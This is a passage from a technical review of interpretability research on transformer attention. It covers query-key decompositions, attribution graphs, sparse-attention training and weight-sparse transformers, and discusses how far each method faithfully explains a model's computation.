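The directions r_c and t_m have no superscript because all the heads share them. Only the middle factor depends on the head and the distance. If a query piece has a value of 2 at position i and a key piece has a value of 3 at position j, a middle factor of 0.5 in one head raises that head's score by 3, while a factor of −0.1 in another head lowers that head's score by 0.6.

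The paper calls each whole term in this sum the data-dependent interaction strength of the pair. The static interaction strength estimates the same quantity without a specific text. It is the middle factor multiplied by the lengths of r_c and t_m, with a sign taken from the average reading of each piece on tokens where it is important. The sign has to come from data because reversing both directions of a piece leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers then standardise the static values within each head, because each head has its own softmax, so raw scores are not comparable across heads.

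This resembles QK attribution with SAE features, but the directions come from splitting W_Q and W_K themselves, and the list is much shorter. The model's second layer (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which make 720 pairs for each head at each distance. With these pieces, each head's W_QK has rank 15 at most, although the head size would allow 128. If the discarded pieces really are unnecessary, attention in this layer is simpler than the size of its weights suggests.

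### One pair that makes several heads look back

One head in the second layer gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token on average, and most of the other heads also favour recent tokens. The same query piece and key piece seem to be responsible in all of them. The query piece is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and the key piece on 99.8 percent. Both have their largest weights in the head that attends most to the previous token, with substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

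Both pieces are almost always active, so this contribution depends largely on the distance between tokens and little on the text. Cheng and colleagues described much the same arrangement in the heads whose attention patterns form diagonal lines.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer's query pieces one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing this piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, and removing any other piece made no visible difference. This is good evidence that one direction in the residual stream supports recent-token attention across the layer.

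Removing the query piece doesn't isolate the pair, however, because it also disables the query piece's interaction with another key piece. That key piece is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the", and is important on 16 percent of tokens. Its interaction with the query piece tends to peak further back, at a distance that varies between heads. One head can attend to a full stop or a line break many tokens earlier, while two others attend to such tokens a few places back. Better evidence for the recent-token pair comes from subtracting only its contribution from the scores on example texts, which eliminated the attention to recent tokens.

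The shared query piece may also be partly a result of how the method penalises pieces. If six heads each need a nearly constant query, one piece that writes to all of them incurs a single importance penalty, while six separate pieces would incur six. The penalty therefore favours combining them even if the heads' behaviours have nothing else in common. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant says the method would also have trouble separating several circuits in a layer if all of them were in use at every position. The almost constant pair could be such a mixture.

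It is less clear what the heads do with the attention. The researchers compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads from and writes to. Across heads, the read directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the write directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads may therefore be collecting different information from the same recent tokens, but the differences from chance are small, and the researchers call this evidence weak.

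### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

A more selective query piece has a large reading on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but its importance is high mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". The piece is usually unimportant when the verb follows "she" or "they".

The difference comes from the key side, where two pieces interact strongly with this query piece. One is active on every "it", and the other is most active on "there" but also on "here" and "it". Without one of these words earlier in the text, even a large reading on the query side barely affects attention. The interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent from the other four.

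Together, the three pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". This could help the model predict what comes next, since "there is" often introduces something new. The detector is crude. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the piece for "there" doesn't respond to the "it" in "make it probable", though the other key piece does.

A singular value decomposition of these terms alone would not separate the two key pieces. At a given distance, one query direction paired with two key directions gives

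r (αt_1 + βt_2)^T

which has rank one, so the decomposition would return a single key direction that blends "it" with "there". VPD can keep them apart because the model needs them on different tokens.

The evidence for the detector comes from example texts and interaction strengths, and doesn't include a targeted ablation like the one for recent tokens. The importance values carry some causal information, since training ties them to whether removing a piece changes the output, but they are a network's estimates. The same four value pieces are most often important alongside each of the two key pieces, which suggests that the two matches trigger similar copying. How later layers use the copied information is unknown.

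### Whether a graph of influences explains a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs with their pieces as nodes, but they argue that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the model's computation. A full explanation would be an algorithm that someone could run to get the output. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the rule that connects them, so the output can't be computed from the graph alone. The edges in their graphs also come from gradients, which are unreliable when a softmax is saturated.

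This objection is only partly right for the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. With attention frozen, such a graph does determine the output on the prompt it was built for, at least before pruning. But it has no rule for computing new attention patterns when a word in the prompt changes, so the objection applies most strongly to attention.

By the same standard, the sums over query and key pieces are more than a record of influence. Given the residual stream at every position, a person could use them to compute approximate attention scores for any text, then apply the softmax to get the attention pattern. The sums don't explain how earlier layers produced the residual stream.

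The researchers' own graphs show that a plausible diagram can be badly misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces behind this prediction with and without requiring the result to survive adversarial removals. The table gives the probability of "her" under three treatments of the pieces outside each graph.

| Graph | Pieces | Others all removed | Others removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
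|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other raises the probability of a pronoun after that verb. The six pieces also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But none of them belongs to a query or key matrix, so the graph can reach the right answer without including whatever made the real model attend to "princess". If only these six pieces remain, every attention score is zero, so each head spreads its weight evenly and "princess" gets a third of it.

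The larger graph includes query and key parts. In the last layer, where the gender information moves, the relevant parts are active on almost every token, so the researchers conclude that the model attends to "princess" there simply because it is the previous token. A graph with frozen attention would have shown the same information moving, but not why the model attends to "princess".

Even so, 150 isn't obviously the right number of pieces, because the number required probably increases with the strength of the adversary. The larger graph also predicts "her" with certainty, although the original model does not. The search optimizes for a high probability of that word instead of agreement with the original model, so pieces that favour other words tend to drop out.

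The same danger appears with a prompt about brackets, which also gives a fuller account of attention. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing what the second attention layer's pieces write at "v" cuts this to 0.015, so they are clearly needed. But if every piece outside the graph is also removed, the probability stays near 1. Within the graph, their importance shows only in the adversarial test, where the probability drops to 0.021.

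The graph suggests a chain across two layers. In the second layer, "v" receives information about the opening bracket, partly because the bracket is recent and partly because it is a boundary in the text. That information helps activate third-layer query pieces for an opening delimiter, which match key pieces at "<". This is Q-composition. When the researchers removed the third layer's contribution at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.02 and that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still gave weight to a closing bracket but favored the wrong type. The ablations show that both layers matter, but the evidence for the link between them comes from gradient attributions.

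### A head in GPT-2 split by sparse weights

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also splits attention weights, but without training an importance network. It approximates each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit is again a rank-one piece, but it reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The fitting procedure is designed to preserve the matrix's output on sample text and doesn't account for how many units the model needs at each token.

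Yan and colleagues used these units to study attention in GPT-2 Small. For each of the 144 heads, they took the 16 query units and 16 key units with the largest weights and calculated the static interaction of each of the 256 pairs. They then ran the five strongest pairs per head on three prompts, for a total of 2,160 cases.

The clearest response came from a head in the tenth layer on "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". One pair lowered the scores on "When", the first token, and raised the scores on most later tokens, by an average of 4.26 over all pairs of positions. Removing the query unit moved attention to "When", changing attention weights by up to 0.775. This effect was much larger than the error from approximating the weights, since removing the unit changed the approximate attention pattern by 2.5, while the average divergence from the true pattern with the unit in place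 was 0.04.

So the unit helps keep this head from attending to the first token by default. Yan and colleagues chose it from many candidates and describe it as a single selected case. Since the first token is a common default, removing any large part of the query might have had a similar effect. Ablating other query units of about the same size would test this. Neither unit in the pair has been interpreted yet, so we know how the pair affects the scores on this prompt but not which properties of the words it compares.

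The units can write to more than one head, but this analysis covers one head at a time, so it adds little evidence about whether heads share computations.

### The dispute over attention superposition

Researchers at Anthropic have become more cautious about whether models spread behaviours across attention heads. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they were more confident that models have attention superposition, both across heads and across layers. Their main evidence for superposition across heads was that transcoders worked worse when each feature could use only one head. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including some of the same people, wrote that they suspect some behaviours are spread over several heads but have no confirmed example in a real large language model.

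The two statements are compatible. The transcoder comparison measures an advantage averaged over thousands of features, and that advantage need not come from superposition. Luger and colleagues are asking for an example of a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The heads that track line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself. Luger and colleagues would also like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak attention of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when it attends strongly. Toy models produce forms of attention superposition, but nobody knows whether heads in real models work that way.

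Bushnaq and colleagues use "superposition" more narrowly than some others do. They apply it only when a layer spreads computations over fewer heads than there are computations, and they note that a computation can span several heads without meeting this condition. For example, one behaviour performed by five heads would not count as superposition.

The recent-token pair doesn't meet either standard. Plotting the heads one at a time would already show several of them attending to recent tokens. The decomposition adds the finding that these heads read the same directions. The "it is" detector is no better a candidate, because it operates mainly in one head.

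The layer does have more pieces in use than heads, but this doesn't establish superposition, since a head can be polysemantic without it. A more direct test would be to delete a piece's weights in all heads but one, keeping a different head's part each time. If the behaviour survived whichever head kept its part, the heads would be redundant. If it disappeared every time and returned only when several heads kept their parts, that would be much stronger evidence for the kind of example that Luger and colleagues want.

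### The size of the model and the cost

The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, including 39 million in the embedding matrix, which the researchers did not decompose. The importance network's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for training the original model. Using parameters times tokens as a rough measure, training the importance network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model, not counting the repeated runs that the adversary needs. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. They suggest reducing the computation by decomposing a model only for a chosen subset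 of text, though this would miss what its heads do on other text.

Sparse weight decomposition takes far less compute. Yan and colleagues split all of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP matrices using 4.2 million tokens, then used another 16.4 million to repair errors that had built up across layers. In their tests on single MLP matrices, the original form of VPD never matched the other methods closely enough for a circuit comparison, although Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose a whole model at once. A weakness of sparse weight decomposition is that it can produce different units from a different sample of text or a different starting point. Its largest test, on a model with 27 billion parameters, replaced one MLP matrix and no attention weights.

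## Training a model to attend to fewer tokens

The methods described so far try to explain the attention patterns a model already has. Another approach is to train the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens, which leaves less attention to explain. A project published in December 2025 did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers penalised the number of positions that heads read from, while holding the loss (average prediction error) near its original value.

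### A gate on every link

A link here means the path through one head from one key position to one query position. An ordinary head has a link from every earlier position, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. In the invented Aunt Sally example, "visiting" and "sad" each got a weight of 0.045, although nothing about them matched the query.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to remove unneeded attention weights. *SPARTAN* (2024) applied gated attention to models that predict how objects affect one another, and it explains why. If only one object matters to a prediction, a model can attend to that object and still put some weight on irrelevant ones without being penalized. If training penalizes every link between objects, the model with the lowest training loss keeps only the link it needs.

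The language models use gates of this kind. Each link has a gate G_ij, which is 1 when open and 0 when closed, and the head's output becomes

output at i = sum over j of G_ij A_ij W_OV x_j

The layer computes the gates as it processes the text, so different texts open different links. An on-off gate has no useful gradient, so training opens and closes gates at random, with probabilities set by the model, and calculates gradients as if each gate could vary smoothly.

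The training objective is

maximise over λ > 0, minimise over the model's weights: expected number of open gates + λ (loss − τ)

Here τ is the highest loss the researchers would accept, which was 3.5 for GPT-2 and 2.29 for OLMo. Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights and adjusting λ. λ rises while the loss is above τ, which gives accuracy more weight, and falls while the loss is below τ, which increases the pressure to close gates. When OLMo's loss jumped about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

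Multiplying by the gates is the only change to the attention calculation, so the weights a head uses no longer have to add up to 1. A head with no relevant token to attend to can close all its gates instead of attending to the first token by default. This probably explains why the sparse GPT-2 attends to the first token mainly in its first three layers and hardly at all from the sixth layer on. In the original GPT-2, attention to that token stays high through the later layers.

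### How few links are enough

OLMo kept its original loss with about 0.4 percent of its links open. In a 512-token text, the length used in training, the average token can attend to about 256 positions, so 0.4 percent is roughly one open link per head for each token. Its benchmark scores stayed close to the original model's.

The researchers also tried texts of 8,192 tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, again leaving about 0.4 percent of links open. The model scored 0.919 on finding a fact hidden in long texts and 0.922 on finding a hidden passkey. A version with ordinary attention and the same further training scored 0.918 and 0.925. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary.

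The method takes fairly little compute. Training on a single GPU took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo. But GPT-2 processed only 64 tokens at a time, and most of the detailed analysis uses that model.

### Fewer heads and links to examine

On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the researchers needed 61 heads to explain the original GPT-2's behaviour and 9 to explain the sparse version's. Those 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns. In further tests, which included indirect object identification and completing a date range with a later year, the researchers kept only the most important heads or links and counted how many it took to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

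They then built ten pruned attribution graphs for GPT-2 over four tasks, using cross-layer transcoders trained separately on the original and sparse models. For each edge between features, they blocked one head or link at a time and measured how much of the edge's value disappeared. These measurements provide information similar to head loadings, but for edges that can cross many layers.

| What the components had to account for | Reduction in heads | Reduction in links |
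|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the preference for the right answer | 1.4 to 4.5 times | 5.4 to 97 times |
| 90 percent of the attribution in the ten graphs | 3.4 times | 16.1 times |

The number of links fell partly because training penalises links directly. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became less spread out, since a model could have closed most of its links and still used every head a little. Closed links contribute exactly zero, so the researchers could skip them, which cut the time to analyse a graph from several hours to several minutes.

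### The opposite of "large"

The researchers closely examined the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`. The sparse GPT-2's graph for it has 82 features after pruning, most of which concern opposites, size, text inside quotation marks, or the predicted word "small". Features for "large" promote "small" in this graph.

In the sparse model, five heads carry 80 percent of the connection. All five are in late layers and work in parallel, each reading from "large" and writing to the final position. The dense model needs more than forty heads to reach the same share.

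Five heads are few enough to examine individually, so the researchers traced which features influenced the queries and keys in each. In their account, the queries depend mainly on features for text inside quotation marks at the final position, and the keys depend on features for size and opposites. An earlier head has probably carried information about "opposite" to "large", as in induction.

The details do not fully support this account. For one of the five heads, the researchers list features at "large" and at an earlier token as the main influences on the query, not the key. They also say their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku the request for an opposite acted on the query side. The two models may use different mechanisms. Steering the features separately in the queries and keys of these five heads would help determine which mechanism the sparse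 GPT-2 uses.

### Why the remaining links stay open

Sparse training leaves fewer attention links to explain, but it doesn't explain why the model forms any of them. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that the features of models designed to be interpretable are units of analysis, not complete explanations. Researchers still have to find which properties of the query and key matched for each remaining link. The lists of influences on queries and keys help, but they cover the two separately, so they don't show which query features matched which key features.

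Positions also still compete with each other. The gates only multiply the softmax's weights, so a position with a closed gate can still reduce the weights on the others. Suppose "Sally" and "sad" both score 4 and "visiting" scores 1, as in the earlier example with a strong rival. If the gate for "sad" closes, "Sally" keeps its weight of 0.49. If "sad" were removed before the softmax, the weight on "Sally" would rise to 0.95. A plot of open links would leave out "sad", even though it cut the weight on "Sally" by about half.

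Each link may also carry more information than before. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers whose attention could give some positions a weight of exactly zero. They could use sparse attention to identify a few influential internal vectors, but could not trace these back to a small set of influential words. As attention became sparser, it agreed less with measures of word importance. They suggest that sparsity may lead a model to spread information across its internal vectors.

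A penalty on links could have the same effect. A head that needs information from both "opposite" and "large" can use one link instead of two if an earlier layer has already combined them at "large". Attention plots would then look simpler, but some of the complexity would have moved into what each position stores. The smaller number of heads is encouraging, but head and link counts don't measure how much extra computation the MLP layers do.

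### How far the findings apply to the original model

The researchers argue that dense models spread behaviours over more components than necessary, and that sparse training reorganises the computation into simpler paths. They don't claim that the training preserves the original circuits, so an explanation of the sparse GPT-2 is an explanation of a different model from the original GPT-2.

They measured the overlap between the two models in important heads and in individual links. On indirect object identification and the year task, 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both models. This is well above chance if the lists are short, since two random sets of 20 of GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 14 percent. They then compared each sparse head's open links with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. The overlap was 5 to 10 percent,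 compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads.

So at least 90 percent of the sparse model's links are typically not among the original head's strongest. This comparison may understate how similar the two models are, because a behaviour could have moved to another head without changing how it works. Some of the difference may also come from the further training, which updated all of GPT-2's weights over 1.2 million steps. Training a copy for as long without the penalty would show how much of the difference comes from training alone.

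The sparse model is best treated as a source of hypotheses about the original. If the sparse model attends to "large" because of a certain pair of features, researchers can look for the same pair in the original and steer those features there.

### Query-key circuits in models with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small OpenAI models from scratch with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the values in each layer's queries and keys. Most heads have 16 query and key channels (coordinates), so if the kept channels were chosen independently, about one of the 16 products in a score would be nonzero. The training doesn't penalise attention links, but it makes the reasons for attention much easier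 to read from the weights.

The models predict Python code. In one task, a model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one that detects either type of mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later head uses the first signal as its key, in a query-key comparison that involves only one channel, and the second as its value. Its query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

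A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it attends equally to all positions and averages a signal for open brackets. This average measures nesting depth. A later head uses it as a query, and the softmax compares the resulting scores with a learned constant that takes up weight without contributing a value. This turns the gradual measure of depth into something close to a yes-or-no answer. For example, if the constant is 12 and there are ten tokens, the tokens together get 2 percent of the weight when each scores 6 and 91 percent when each scores 12.

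Gao and colleagues confirmed on new inputs that the model fails where this explanation predicts, a test that few explanations of attention have passed. Because the first head takes an average, a long list should dilute the bracket signal, and the model does wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

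A third circuit, which resembles induction, tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its initial value. A later head matches "current" in its query with the copied name in its keys and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues chose all three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

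Pruning a model to isolate such circuits can remove the part that explains attention. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the method on a model trained on simple stories. On prompts where "he" or "she" must match an earlier name, one head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key parts, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because its remaining value channels respond strongly only to names. The six-piece graph for "The princess lost" had the same fault.

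The post's author set removed parts to zero when building circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The author suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits.

Other work on sparse weights has added little about queries and keys so far. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from one of the OpenAI models, but only from its MLP layers. For 15 percent of these weights, they found a short description of when the weight matters that held up on new text. Yan and colleagues compared their decomposition of GPT-2 Small with a model trained from scratch to have equally sparse weights. After fine-tuning, the decomposed model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained from scratch, and needed less than 1 percent as much training text.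 But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the fine-tuned version is not exactly the original model either.

Training a model with sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model along with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective favors accurate text prediction when the earlier layers come from one model and the later layers from the other.

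They tested this with a sparse four-layer model whose circuit for closing strings resembles the one above. They changed the signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways. However, that signal affects what the head copies. Making the same change to the signal that detects either type of mark would test whether the dense model also finds the opening mark in the same way.
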